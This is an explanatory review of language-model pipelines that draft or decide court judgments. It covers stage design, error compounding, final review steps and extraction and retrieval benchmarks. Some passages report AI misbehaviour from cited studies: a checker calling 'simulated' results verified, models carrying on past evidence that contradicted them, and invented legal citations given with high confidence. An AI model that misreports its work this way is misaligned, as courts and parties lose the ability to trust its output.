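# Language-Model Pipelines That Draft or Decide Court Judgments: Reliability, the Final Judge Step and Accountability

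## How a judgment-writing pipeline is built

A judgment-writing pipeline is a computer program that turns the written material of a court case into the text of a judgment through a fixed sequence of stages. One stage extracts the facts, another looks for the law, another works out the sum to be paid or the sentence, and another writes a draft. Language models do most of this, and each stage builds on the output of earlier ones. The last automated stage is the judge step, which reviews, rewrites or issues the judgment. Researchers in China have published several such programs since 2024 and tested them on cases that Chinese courts had already decided.

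A mistake can enter at any stage, and later stages often carry it forward. The judge step is the last chance to catch it before a person reads the text. Its ability to do so depends first on which pieces of text the program passes to it.

### What a judgment has to contain

*Unified-MAS* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes such a program and a useful example case. A plaintiff identified only as "xx Song" sued a kindergarten in Beijing over a cut to the face, near the eye, during a kite activity on 21 April 2023. The claims include 6,900 yuan for medical costs, 4,000 for lost wages, 3,000 for transport, 10,000 for mental distress and 40,000 for future treatment. The case falls under "personality rights", a category of Chinese civil law that covers a person's life, body, health, name and reputation.

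A court deciding this case has to establish the facts about how the cut happened, what the staff were doing, and which costs Song actually incurred. It has to identify the law on when a kindergarten is liable for an injury and give reasons that connect that law to the facts. Finally, it makes an order, such as requiring the kindergarten to pay a certain sum.

In the English version that a court website posted in 2026, Article 155 of the *Civil Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2023)* requires a written judgment to state the claim and what the parties dispute, the facts the court found, the law it applied and why, the outcome and the reasons for it, who bears the litigation expenses, and how long the parties have to appeal and to which court. The judges and the court clerk sign the judgment, and the court adds its seal.

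American federal courts have a similar rule. *Rule 52. Findings and Conclusions by the Court; Judgment on Partial Findings* requires a judge who tries a case without a jury to find the facts specifically and state the conclusions of law separately. Open Casebook's *Lansford-Coaldale Joint Water Authority v. Tonolli Corp*, a teaching text, gives policy reasons for the rule. Written findings help an appeal court review the decision, clarify what the case has settled for good, and force the trial judge to take more care. An appeal court can still review findings written by a program, but the extra care is harder to preserve because it was supposed to come from the effort of writing them.

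### Assisting, drafting and deciding

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It continues a user's prompt one word or word fragment at a time. The process is the same whether or not the resulting sentence is true, so a model can produce an invented authority (a case, statute or quotation that does not exist) as fluently as a real one. Most systems also choose each word with some randomness. Lin and colleagues ran their model at a "temperature" of 1.0, a setting that leaves considerable room for chance, so two runs on the Song case could end in different texts.

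Pipelines usually use retrieval to help keep models from inventing legal authorities. The program searches a collection of statutes or cases and adds the results to the prompt, so the model need not rely on what it learned in training. The review *From single-agent to multi-agent* (2025) describes legal retrieval as a foundation for nearly every other legal application. *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization* (2026) takes the same view because statutes and precedents supply the major premise of the legal argument, the general rule applied to the facts of the case. If the search returns the wrong rule, sound reasoning from it will still give a wrong result.

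Courts can use these programs to assist, draft or decide. A program assists when it performs a limited task, such as finding similar cases, and a person reads the results and writes the judgment. It drafts when it produces the full text and the human judge (the person who holds judicial office and signs the judgment) checks and changes it. It decides when its output settles the case, either because the court issues the text directly or because the human judge signs without forming their own view. Delegation means letting someone or something other than the appointed decision-maker decide a case.

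The same software can be used to draft judgments or to decide cases. The difference depends on what the human judge does, which can't be determined from the code. Published programs make the distinction even less clear. The prompt for the Song case gives the model the role of "a rigorous and impartial presiding judge" and asks it for the final ruling, which is deciding. In their ethics statement, however, Lin and colleagues recommend using the system as an assistant, with human review of consequential outputs. Jia, Yue and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Ready Jurist One*, the source of the test cases, that their system is not meant to make actual legal decisions.

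### One program, stage by stage

"MAS" in Unified-MAS stands for multi-agent system, a set of model calls with different roles. Models also did much of the designing. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, searched Google, GitHub and Google Scholar for material on legal adjudication and wrote a set of specialised stages. AFlow, a method that searches for good ways to connect such stages, then used the smaller Gemini-3-Flash to write the code that joins them. (One passage in the paper credits the workflow to a rival method, MAS-Zero, but the captions name AFlow.) The resulting sequence is fixed, so every case goes through the same steps.

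| Stage | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Case structurer | The original case text | Parties, cause of action, arguments, summary of evidence, money claims |
| Legal search | Cause of action, arguments | Relevant laws |
| Fact analyser | Arguments, summary of evidence, cause of action, parties | "Verified facts" |
| Damages calculator | Money claims, verified facts, relevant laws, cause of action | Damages table |
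| Judgment drafter | Everything the case structurer returned, relevant laws, verified facts, damages table | Draft judgment |
| Judge step | Original case text, verified facts, draft judgment | Final judgment text |

In the Song case, the structurer would return the two parties, the type of dispute, each side's account, a digest of the evidence and the list of sums. No other component reads the original case until the judge step. If the case material includes a doctor's opinion that the scar needs further treatment and the structurer omits it, the fact analyser, the calculator and the drafter all work without it, although 40,000 yuan may depend on it.

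The next stage searches for relevant law using the type of dispute and the parties' arguments, before any stage has considered which side's account is right. The fact analyser does not receive the laws. A court normally moves back and forth between law and facts, because the applicable rule and the relevant facts depend on each other. The program goes through the stages only once, so it does not search again if the fact analyser concludes that the injury happened in a way neither party stressed. Under the design instructions, a model also summarises or uses the search results at a retrieval stage, so the "relevant laws" passed to later stages may be a model's summary of the statutes rather than their wording.

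The fact analyser has to establish facts and causation from conflicting statements. Its first version was a single model call, with a prompt that told the model to act as a senior investigator. The tuned version makes two calls. The first applies rules for the type of dispute (injury, financial or divorce) and writes a factual analysis, and the second uses that analysis to produce a finding on liability. In the code, the label "verified" means only that the fact analyser has returned a statement. No document or witness has confirmed it.

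In the printed code, the tuned fact analyser reads its evidence from a field named "evidence", but the workflow sends it a field named "evidence_summary". The listing is abridged, so other code may well translate between the two names. If none does, the stage substitutes an empty field and continues without the evidence.

The tuning method matters for how far one can trust these intermediate results. Lin and colleagues had no answer key for the separate stages, only the reference judgment, meaning the decision the real court gave. They therefore measured how predictable the reference judgment became as each stage added its output:

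J = (1/n) × Σ log P(yⱼ | q, A)

Here, y is the reference answer, n is its length in words or word fragments, q is the case, and A is everything the stages have produced so far. A higher J means a model gives the real outcome a higher probability. The score for a stage combines the improvement in J over answering directly (weight 0.4) with a measure of how steadily J has risen from stage to stage (weight 0.6). The reward is the change in that score from one stage to the next. In each of ten rounds, the designing model rewrote the stage with the lowest average reward, using 16 cases.

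This is a sensible way to work around missing labels, but it rewards text that helps predict the known outcome. A fact analyser could score well with a wrong account of the kite accident if that account made the right award easier to predict. High rewards are therefore weak evidence that the findings of fact are correct, and Article 155 requires the findings as well as the outcome.

The damages calculator is another language model call, which takes the claims, facts and laws and returns a table of what the plaintiff should receive. The instructions for designing stages rule out calculator tools in code and assign calculations to the model, so a model adds up Song's bills by producing text. The drafter then combines the structured brief, laws, facts and damages table into a formal judgment. Article 155 also requires the judgment to allocate litigation expenses and name the court of appeal.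 No stage is dedicated to either task, so these parts appear only if the drafter or the judge step supplies them.

### What reaches the judge step

The last call receives the original case, the verified facts and the legal draft as a single block of text, each under its own label. According to a comment in the code, this call is meant to produce the final synthesis and enforce rules on limitation periods (the deadlines for suing), grounds for divorce, and causation. Only the causation rules seem likely to matter for a kite injury in a kindergarten, unless the suit was filed late.

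Having the original case text helps the judge step catch errors in the draft. If the draft awarded Song 9,600 yuan for medical costs where the claim was 6,900, the judge step would have both numbers to compare. This would be an error of commission, a mistake visible in the text. The structurer's dropping of the doctor's opinion is an error of omission. It is harder to catch because the draft reads smoothly without the opinion, but the judge step could in principle recover it from the original text.

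The judge step is less able to check the law and the damages, because it receives the retrieved laws and the damages table only to the extent that the draft repeats them. If the draft cites an article that the search never returned, a reviewer with the search results could notice the mismatch and suspect that the article was invented. The judge step can rely only on what its model learned about Chinese statutes in training. It also cannot compare the award in the draft with the calculator's table to see whether the drafter copied a figure wrongly. Adding the search results would not fully solve the problem, because they would not include a provision that the search missed.

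The "original case" that enters the pipeline is a model's extract from a finished judgment. Jia and colleagues took Chinese court judgments, collected from 2025 onward, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the parties' details, claims, defences and evidence, the findings of neutral third parties, and the court's decision, which serves as the answer key. A human judge had therefore already sorted the evidence and written up what seemed to matter. A real case file is longer and messier, and nobody has yet decided which parts of it are important.

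The six stages also cannot ask questions. Under the Civil Procedure Law, the parties make statements in court, present documents and may put forward new evidence, and they may question witnesses with the court's consent. A human judge who finds the transport claim poorly supported can ask Song for the receipts, but the program has to write the judgment without them.

Unusable output from a stage does not normally stop the process either. Most stages are supposed to return labelled fields. If legal search returns something else, such as an apology or an error message, the code converts it to text and passes it on as the relevant laws. It handles a malformed draft or final answer the same way. If the case structurer leaves out a field, the code inserts a blank. Structurer output with no labelled fields at all would crash the program, which is arguably safer than continuing. Bad output can get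 through because the instructions deliberately forbid code that validates or parses what a model returns. They leave all such checks to model prompts, even though an ordinary program could easily confirm that a cited article number exists or that a column of figures adds up.

Finally, the judge step returns a new text. It does not accept or reject the draft, list its changes, or send anything back to an earlier stage. It may correct errors in the draft, leave them in, or introduce new ones that no later stage will check.

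Lin and colleagues argue that separate legal stages make the reasoning traceable and easier to validate. They contrast this with the workflow AFlow built, which has no such stages and relies more on general prompts and a vote among several drafts. The stages produce intermediate results that a person could inspect, but the program returns only the final text and the total cost of the model calls. Unless the operator separately stores the brief, the search results and the damages table, a human judge has no more to check than if a single prompt had produced everything.

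### Other ways to divide the work and end it

For the same Song case, Unified-MAS with GPT-5-Mini as designer produced thirteen stages instead of six, including a timeline of events, a stage that links statutes to facts, and a consistency check. The check comes before the stage that writes the judgment, so it covers the working material but not the text the parties would read. *AppellateGen* (2026), a system for appeals, has stages that identify the disputed issues, find the relevant statutes, work out a rationale for the verdict and write the document. No separate reviewer follows the writing stage. More stages allow more specialised prompts, but *From single-agent to multi-agent* also lists greater complexity and a higher risk of errors among the drawbacks of such systems.

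Designs differ most in their final step. The six-stage program ends by rewriting its draft. *AgentsCourt* (He, Cao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system, ends similarly: it simulates a court debate, retrieves legal material and then refines the decision. Rewriting lets the model fix a problem immediately, but the final text alone does not show whether the model identified a mistake or just happened to phrase the passage differently.

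A pass/reject reviewer reads the draft and either approves it or returns it with comments for redrafting. *VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses such a loop, but a draft also moves on once it reaches the maximum number of rounds, and a further model call then writes the final verdict. In a system like this, a draft may leave the loop without the reviewer's approval, and the final verdict is not quite the text the reviewer read.

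Explicit answers are also easier to measure. Researchers can plant an error in a stage's input, for instance by changing the date of the kite accident, and check whether a later stage flags it. The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that a reviewer identifies as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that it rejects. Researchers need both rates, because a reviewer that rejected every draft would have a perfect catch rate but be useless to a court. If the judge step rewrites the draft instead of giving an explicit answer, researchers have to compare the text before and after to decide whether the error is gone.

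A pipeline can also end by writing several drafts and choosing one. Lin and colleagues print an example, the program that AFlow produced without the specialised legal stages. One model call assesses the evidence, and a second deducts amounts the parties have not admitted, works out each side's share of liability and calculates the total. A judgment prompt then runs three times on that same analysis, and a last call selects the draft most consistent with the others. This can filter out odd wording or a stray figure in one draft, but it does much less against a mistake in the shared analysis. If the second call wrongly struck out the amount for Song's future treatment, all three drafts would probably omit it, and a reader could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

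### Judge step, model grader and human judge

The word "judge" causes some confusion in this literature because it can also mean a language model that researchers use to grade their experiments, which is not part of the pipeline. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o as the grader. They gave it the reference judgment and told it to score the program's answer from 0 to 10 for how fully and accurately it covered the core points, with no deductions for length or style. After the scores were rescaled to 100, AFlow with the specialised stages scored 44.29 on the court cases when Gemini-3-Flash ran every stage.

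The grader's task is much easier than the judge step's because the grader compares a text with a known answer. In the Song case, the grader would have the real court's award in its prompt. The judge step has to assess the draft without a reference judgment, as it would in a live case. Good performance as a grader therefore doesn't establish that a model can find errors in a draft when it has no reference.

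The human judge has no answer key either, but can reopen the file, call the parties back or refuse to sign. Nobody can tell from the pipeline's code whether a particular judge will do any of this when given a finished, well-written draft.

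## What theory says about errors across stages and a final check

Probability theory gives a first estimate of how often a pipeline would produce a wrong judgment and how good a judge step must be to make much difference. Real pipelines break the assumptions behind this estimate, sometimes in ways that weaken the judge step in particular.

### Five stages at 95%

Suppose five stages run before the judge step, as in the six-stage program for the Song case. Each stage does its job correctly in 95% of cases, and a single mistake anywhere makes the judgment wrong. Suppose also that the mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake at one stage makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five stages are right is then

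0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If each stage is right 95% of the time, about 23% of drafts would be wrong. The 95% is an illustration, not a measurement, and the result is sensitive to it. About 5% of drafts would be wrong if each stage were right 99% of the time, and about 41% if each were right 90% of the time.

A similar result holds even if the stages' errors are not independent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses each stage's conditional success rate, which is the chance that it succeeds given that every earlier stage did. If each of the five stages fails at most 5% of the time after correct input, the whole chain succeeds at least 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75% of the time. The 5% is hard to establish. A researcher who tests a damages calculator on tidy, hand-prepared facts learns how often it fails on those facts, but the rate may be quite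 different on the text that a fact analyser passes along.

### A reviewer that accepts or rejects

The easiest judge step to analyse reads each draft and either accepts or rejects it. A false acceptance is a wrong draft that gets through, and its probability (written Pr) is

Pr(false acceptance) = Pr(wrong) × Pr(accepted given wrong)

The last factor is one minus the catch rate. With a 60% catch rate, false acceptances make up 0.23 × 0.40, or about 9%, of all cases. Someone who receives an accepted judgment needs to know the share of accepted judgments that are wrong, which leaves rejected drafts out of the total. The table gives this share for 1,000 drafts, with a 5% false alarm rate wherever there is a review.

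| Catch rate | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Rejected | Share of accepted judgments that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 774 | 226 | 0 | 23% |
| 20% | 735 | 181 | 84 | 20% |
| 60% | 735 | 90 | 174 | 11% |
| 97% | 735 | 7 | 258 | 1% |

A reviewer with a 20% catch rate is barely better than no reviewer. It rejects 39 correct drafts along with 45 wrong ones, so nearly half of its rejections are mistaken.

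Catch rates that low do occur. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports a catch rate of about 20% for a checker of edited spreadsheets, even though a separate program recalculated every formula for it. The figure is rough because it comes from a company's test of its own product and rests on only six repaired tasks.

Some systems send rejected drafts back for another attempt. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, show that with unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answers approaches the reviewer's precision, which is the share of its accepted answers that are correct. In the example, precision is 89% with a 60% catch rate and 80% with a 20% catch rate. This result assumes that a new attempt has some chance of being right. If the case structurer dropped the doctor's opinion from Song's file, every redraft uses the same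 incomplete file. The loop then produces wrong drafts until the reviewer accepts one or the permitted rounds run out, as can happen in the system by Liao and colleagues.

### A judge step that rewrites

For a judge step that rewrites the draft, like the one in the six-stage program, the useful comparison is accuracy before and after. Let p be the share of drafts that are correct beforehand, r the repair rate (the share of wrong drafts that it makes right) and d the rate at which it spoils correct drafts. Accuracy afterwards is

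p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r

Rewriting therefore helps only if r is greater than d × p/(1 − p). At p = 0.774, p/(1 − p) is about 3.4, so a judge step that spoils 5% of correct drafts has to repair about 17% of wrong ones to break even. If it spoils 10% and repairs 30%, accuracy falls from 77.4% to 76.4%.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) distinguished keeping right answers from fixing wrong ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, shows that when 75% of drafts are correct, a rewriting step breaks even only if it fixes wrong drafts at 3 times the rate at which it spoils correct ones. When 95% are correct, it must fix them at 19 times that rate. Improving the earlier stages therefore makes it harder for a rewriting judge step to be useful, because there are more correct drafts to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair.

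Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 openly available models to reconsider their own answers without any new information. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on yes/no questions about a passage, in 10 of 28 on school arithmetic, and in 9 of 26 on questions about inferring causes from correlations. On the yes/no questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell, because it had started at 89% and so had many more right answers than wrong ones. It corrected 122 answers and made 159 wrong. At the same two rates, revision would raise the accuracy of a pipeline that starts at 77% by nearly four points.

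A designer can't assume that such rates carry over from one system to another, though. Reitich had one small model solve 500 arithmetic problems with another model's worked solution in the prompt, which is close to what a judge step does with a draft. Llama 3.2 got 83.8% right on its own, but only 67.4% when given solutions from Mistral, which got 34.6% right on its own. A capable judge step might similarly do better with the case file alone than with the file and a poor draft.

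*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) writes the repair rate as the chance of detecting an error times the chance of fixing it once detected. Catching 60% of errors and fixing half of those gives r = 30%. The spoiling rate is likewise the false alarm rate times the chance that an unnecessary correction breaks something. Fixing an error usually takes information as well as suspicion. Without a reference to consult, a model's chance of repairing a fact it never learned is near zero. A judge step without the search results can therefore do little about a suspicious citation except delete it or guess another.

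Repeating the judge step does not remove the limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that accuracy settles at r/(r + d) if both rates stay the same from round to round. With r = 30% and d = 5%, it settles at about 86%.

### Why the errors are not independent

Stages often use the same model and inputs, so their errors tend to fall on the same cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proves that multiplying the success rates of single steps can then give a figure that is too high or too low. If two stages are each right half the time, multiplication gives a 25% chance that both are right. The true figure is 50% if they succeed on the same cases, and zero if each succeeds only where the other fails.

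Multiplying the success rates of each stage may be too pessimistic in practice. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on chains of requests to software services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single tasks, which would imply about 35% success on chains of twenty, but it passed 72.7% of them. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which covered only the last task and the earlier results it depended on. Fewer errors could be ignored in a judgment, because its findings matter as well as its outcome. Even so, the 77% estimate for five stages could be too low.

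The same clustering weakens the judge step. If drafts go wrong mainly in hard cases, a judge model similar to the drafting model is likely to fail in those cases too. The catch rate measures only how many wrong drafts the judge detects, so a judge that answers 95% of all questions correctly may still miss most of the errors that reach it.

Some evidence for this comes from law, though from multiple-choice questions rather than judgments. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. This is a poor sign for pipelines that write several drafts and keep the most typical one, even if a different model writes each draft.

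Using a different model for the judge step helps, but has limits. Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from being checked by a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models that share a developer or a base design, but also between more accurate models. More accurate models may therefore leave fewer errors for a second model to catch, but the second model may share more of those that remain.

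In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to break the pattern. They gave six small models questions about medical images and asked them to check the answers. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. The odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had made the error itself, even when the answer's source was hidden. When the checker solved the question afresh without seeing the answer, it made the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. A narrower check, which named the one visible detail on which the answer depended and looked only for that, did somewhat better. It caught 24% of the wrong answers that had previously been accepted, but also overturned 12% of the correct ones. In the Song case, the equivalent would be to ask which receipt supports the 3,000 yuan for transport, rather than whether the judgment is right.

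Shared input can do more damage than a shared model. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted factual errors in six arrangements of model calls that answered questions from several documents. An error in the input shared by all the calls lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model. An error given to only one call lowered it by about 2 to 4 points, presumably because the others still had the correct text. A pipeline whose middle stages all depend on one case structurer is closer to the shared-input condition. The judge step avoids this dependence only if it reads and uses the original text.

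### What a draft cannot reveal

In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on legal AI, Williams (2026) concludes that reviewing a model's output cannot, even in principle, find errors of omission. A reviewer can look up a suspicious citation, but nothing in a draft points to a controlling precedent that the model missed. To find it, the reviewer has to do the research again.

That is a little too strong, because a reviewer can catch some omissions with a checklist. For example, a draft with no order on litigation expenses plainly fails Article 155. But a reviewer could not learn from a general checklist that Song's file once contained a doctor's opinion about the scar.

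Omissions limit the share of wrong drafts that a reviewer can catch. Suppose a third of wrong drafts are wrong only because something is missing, and the reviewer sees only the draft. If it catches 90% of the visible errors and none of the omissions, its overall catch rate is 60%. Catching every visible error would raise the rate only to 67%, and going higher would require information beyond the draft. An experiment that planted only visible errors would find a 90% catch rate for this reviewer, so interpreting any published rate requires knowing what kinds of error were tested.

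### Where errors began in other multi-agent systems

Several research groups have traced errors through systems that answer general questions, write software or compile research reports. These tests did not involve legal work, so they show what can go wrong in a chain of model calls but not how often it would happen in a court's pipeline.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six systems. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In ten runs, a managing model passed the other models a garbled or substituted task, so they worked carefully on the wrong question. A case structurer that misstated a claim would have the same effect.

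In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. The models acted on this evidence in only seven of them. Their output usually didn't mention it, but in 19 runs a model acknowledged it and carried on. One checker noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. A typical response changed the next action but left the mistaken premise behind it uncorrected.

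These figures can't serve as catch rates. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every run in which a model used the evidence and avoided failure. The annotator was also a language model, Claude, and Wang and colleagues had no human annotations of the same records to compare with Claude's. Still, the runs show that a model given the right evidence may not use it, and this applies to a judge step that receives the original case text.

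Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured the effect of a last stage directly, using multiple-choice questions. One model proposed an answer, another worked through it and a "critic" gave the final answer. Depending on the model, critics changed 2.7% to 5.2% of answers from wrong to right and 0.3% to 1.9% from right to wrong. It is unclear whether the first range is a share of all answers or only of those that were wrong before the critic saw them, and likewise whether the second is a share of all answers or only of those that were right. The figures therefore can't be used directly in the formula for rewriting.

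The last stage can also be the main source of errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors in three systems that search the web and write reports with citations. The model that assembled the final report introduced 84.7%, 52.6% and 100% of them. In the first two systems, this model was among the more careful components, but it wrote the text that readers saw, and many earlier mistakes never reached the report. Most of its errors in those two systems were missing or incomplete citations, while most in the third, which ran on a smaller model, were unsupported statements.

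The tracing method probably exaggerates the share of errors that come from the last stage. It starts from the final report and moves back to an earlier stage only if it finds no fault in the later one, so when both contributed to a bad sentence, it attributes the error to the later one. The result seems to conflict with the early errors that Wang and colleagues found because the two groups counted different things. A misunderstanding of the task tends to enter near the start, while a citation can go missing whenever a model rewrites the text, so a pipeline that ends by rewriting its draft risks both errors.

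Hirsch and colleagues also tried to repair the first system by giving the assembling model extracts from the source documents instead of notes written by earlier stages. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, but the gain is uncertain because each figure has a standard error of about four points.

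## Tests of fact extraction and legal retrieval

Researchers have used real legal texts to test how well programs handle the first two stages, extracting the facts and finding the law. Success rates range from under 10% to over 90%, and much of the difference depends on how much work a court had already done on the material.

### Facts that a court has already found

A court works from pleadings (each side's statement of its claim or defence), evidence such as receipts and medical records, and hearing transcripts. A program that extracts facts from pleadings must list what each party asserts and what the other side admits. With evidence, it must match each document to the claim it supports, such as a taxi receipt to Song's 3,000 yuan for transport. Transcripts are messier because a witness can give one time for the accident and correct it an hour later. Even after perfect extraction, a court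 still has to decide which of the conflicting accounts to believe.

Most benchmarks do not test this work. *SG-LegalCite* (Lee, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve earlier collections for testing case search, with material from India, China, Germany, the United States, Canada and the European Court of Human Rights. All twelve take their queries from finished judgments, probably because many courts publish judgments in bulk with the answer in the same document, while case files are mostly private and come without an answer key. As with the Song case, input taken from a judgment is tidier than a live case file, and it may hint at the result because a human judge wrote the facts with the outcome in mind.

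Extracting facts is easier when a judgment already states them in one passage, as every guilty verdict in Slovakia does. *What Are the Facts?* (Bendová, Knap and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of copying out that passage, which describes what the offender did. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 returned a passage for 98.75% of 400 verdicts. In 91.75% of the 400, the text matched the passage that law students had marked, to within 5% of the characters. A set of search patterns with no language model scored 97% and 89.5% on the same measures, mainly because Slovak courts space out the letters of the words that open each part of a verdict. Since a program can score this well largely from typography, the test measures how well it locates a passage and gives little evidence of whether it could work out what happened.

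The share of close matches fell to 84% on 200 verdicts chosen for their odd formatting or wording. Five verdicts in the main set produced no output because they were too long or set off the model's content filter, probably by mentioning drugs, which is a serious problem for a tool meant for criminal courts. Only 26 of 100 Gemini outputs were identical to the source, though 99 were at least 90% the same. Bendová and colleagues therefore used ordinary code to replace each output with the matching passage from the original. This guarantees the exact wording but can't recover a passage that the model missed.

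### Missed issues and invented citations

In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, a harder task. It had to break Italian tax judgments into the legal issues decided, with the facts, legal references and reasoning for each. Two experts with doctorates in tax law checked the results for 50 judgments drawn at random from about 330,000.

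The model's errors at this stage were mostly omissions. Only 4 of the 78 issues it returned were absent from the judgments, but it found just 70% of the issues on one expert's list and 82% on the other's. The model was prompted for the main issues, "typically one or two", which explains some of the omissions. The experts also disagreed somewhat, listing 47 and 37 issues for the same 20 judgments. When the model did find an issue, they rated its list of facts 4.7 out of 5 on average.

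The experts rejected 31 of the 264 legal references (11.7%) as hallucinated. Twenty of these were supposed legal principles, and 12 of the 20 were phrases that did appear in the judgment but aren't recognised principles. Without those 12, about 7% of the references had no basis in the text.

Piccioli and colleagues removed bad references with a filter that uses no language model. The filter first looks for the exact words of the citation in the judgment. If that fails, it converts the citations in both texts to standard identifiers and compares them. As a last resort, it looks for the document's number with the right year within 100 characters. A principle has to appear both in the judgment and on a list of 182 that the experts drew up. Counted per citation rather than per draft, the filter removed 29 of the 31 bad references (94%) and 7 of the 233 good ones (3%). The two bad references it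 missed made up 0.9% of those remaining, and they combined a number and year found in the judgment with the wrong court.

The filter works this well because every valid citation is already in the source text. A pipeline drafting a new judgment has no fixed set of valid citations. Checking its citations against the search results or an official index would still miss a real authority used for the wrong purpose. DeepSeek was wrong about why the judge had cited something in about one in five of its explanations.

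Splitting extraction into stages and adding a final check does not reliably improve it. Batitucci, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Orchestration*, tested this on criminal decisions of Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça. The models filled in an index sheet for each decision, with its legal thesis, the precedents and statutes it cited, and search terms. The study compared a single prompt with JAMEX, a pipeline of specialised stages with a final validator that sent faulty fields back for correction. Each cell of the table gives the average F1 for the single prompt, then for JAMEX. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the output includes wrong items or leaves out right ones.

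| Run | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 300 decisions | 0.83 → 0.93 | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.62 → 0.65 |
| Full set, up to 2 corrections | 0.89 → 0.93 | 0.73 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.59 |
| Full set, up to 5 corrections | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.73 → 0.68 | 0.64 → 0.62 |

In the run with more corrections, GPT-5 lost its advantage. The share of its listed statute references that were right fell from 95% with the single prompt to 57% with JAMEX. JAMEX finished only 779 of the full set of 1,225 decisions in that run, while the single prompt finished 1,216, so the two averages cover different cases.

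These results don't isolate the effect of the validator, because the specialised stages changed too. The answer key is also weak, because another model wrote it from prompts designed by experts, and GPT-5 graded all the output, including its own. Small differences in the table may mean little, but the results don't support the idea that more rounds of checking automatically improve extraction.

### How a program searches for law

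Models need a retrieval stage because their recall of legal sources is poor. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), which used about 24,000 test items from 1,000 American judicial opinions, even the strongest models scored below 7 out of 100 at recovering the right citation without a search tool. Recall also varies by jurisdiction. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), three models answered questions about the European Union's data protection regulation almost perfectly, yet invented most of their citations to the Saudi data protection law. Results were similar in English and Arabic. The models gave a confidence of at least 0.8 for 91% of the invented citations, so their stated confidence would not have helped much in detecting them.

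Older search programs match words in the query to words in the texts. BM25, the standard method, gives more weight to rare words than to common ones. Dense retrieval compares meanings. A model converts each provision or case into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts the query too and returns the texts whose numbers are closest. "My child was hurt at nursery" can match a provision on the liability of kindergartens even if they have no words in common. Many systems add reranking, in which another method reorders the top results before the first few go to the drafting model.

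### Missing the controlling provision

Searching by similar meaning works poorly when one provision relies on another. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from South Korean fire safety law. The question is whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area that decides if a storey is "windowless", a label that brings expensive equipment requirements. The fire safety decree defines a windowless storey but leaves the definition of "floor area" to a decree under the Building Act. A search on the question easily finds the first provision. The second, which settles the answer, is harder to find because it reads like a general text about measuring buildings.

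Chae and colleagues tested search on 876 real questions that the National Fire Agency had answered, with 4,467 provisions to search. BM25 put only 23% of the relevant provisions in the top ten results. BGE-M3, the better of two dense retrieval models, managed 54%. They then reranked the results using the citations between provisions:

new score = s + β × B × (1 − s)

Here, s is the similarity between the provision and the question, B is a bonus for each link from a top result, and β sets how much the bonus counts. The factor (1 − s) means the bonus mostly helps provisions that the search had ranked low. The bonus shrinks for provisions that cite, or are cited by, almost all others. Adding it raised the top-ten figure for the other dense model, Qwen3-Emb-0.6B, from 49% to 53%, but for BGE-M3 only from 54% to 55%. The best combination found only 75% of the relevant provisions in the top 50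 results.

The drafting model could limit the damage from a missing provision by flagging the gap. To test this, Chae and colleagues wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each required two linked provisions. With both provisions in the prompt, five models answered 79% to 86% of the questions correctly. When the second provision was withheld, the correct answer was "Cannot be determined", and the prompt told the models to choose it if the evidence was insufficient. GPT-4o chose it 72% of the time, while the four open-weight models, from the Qwen3, Exaone and HyperClovaX families, chose it 43% to 54% of the time. Further training on legal texts made the two Qwen3 models more accurate when they had both provisions, but less likely to choose "Cannot be determined" when one was missing.

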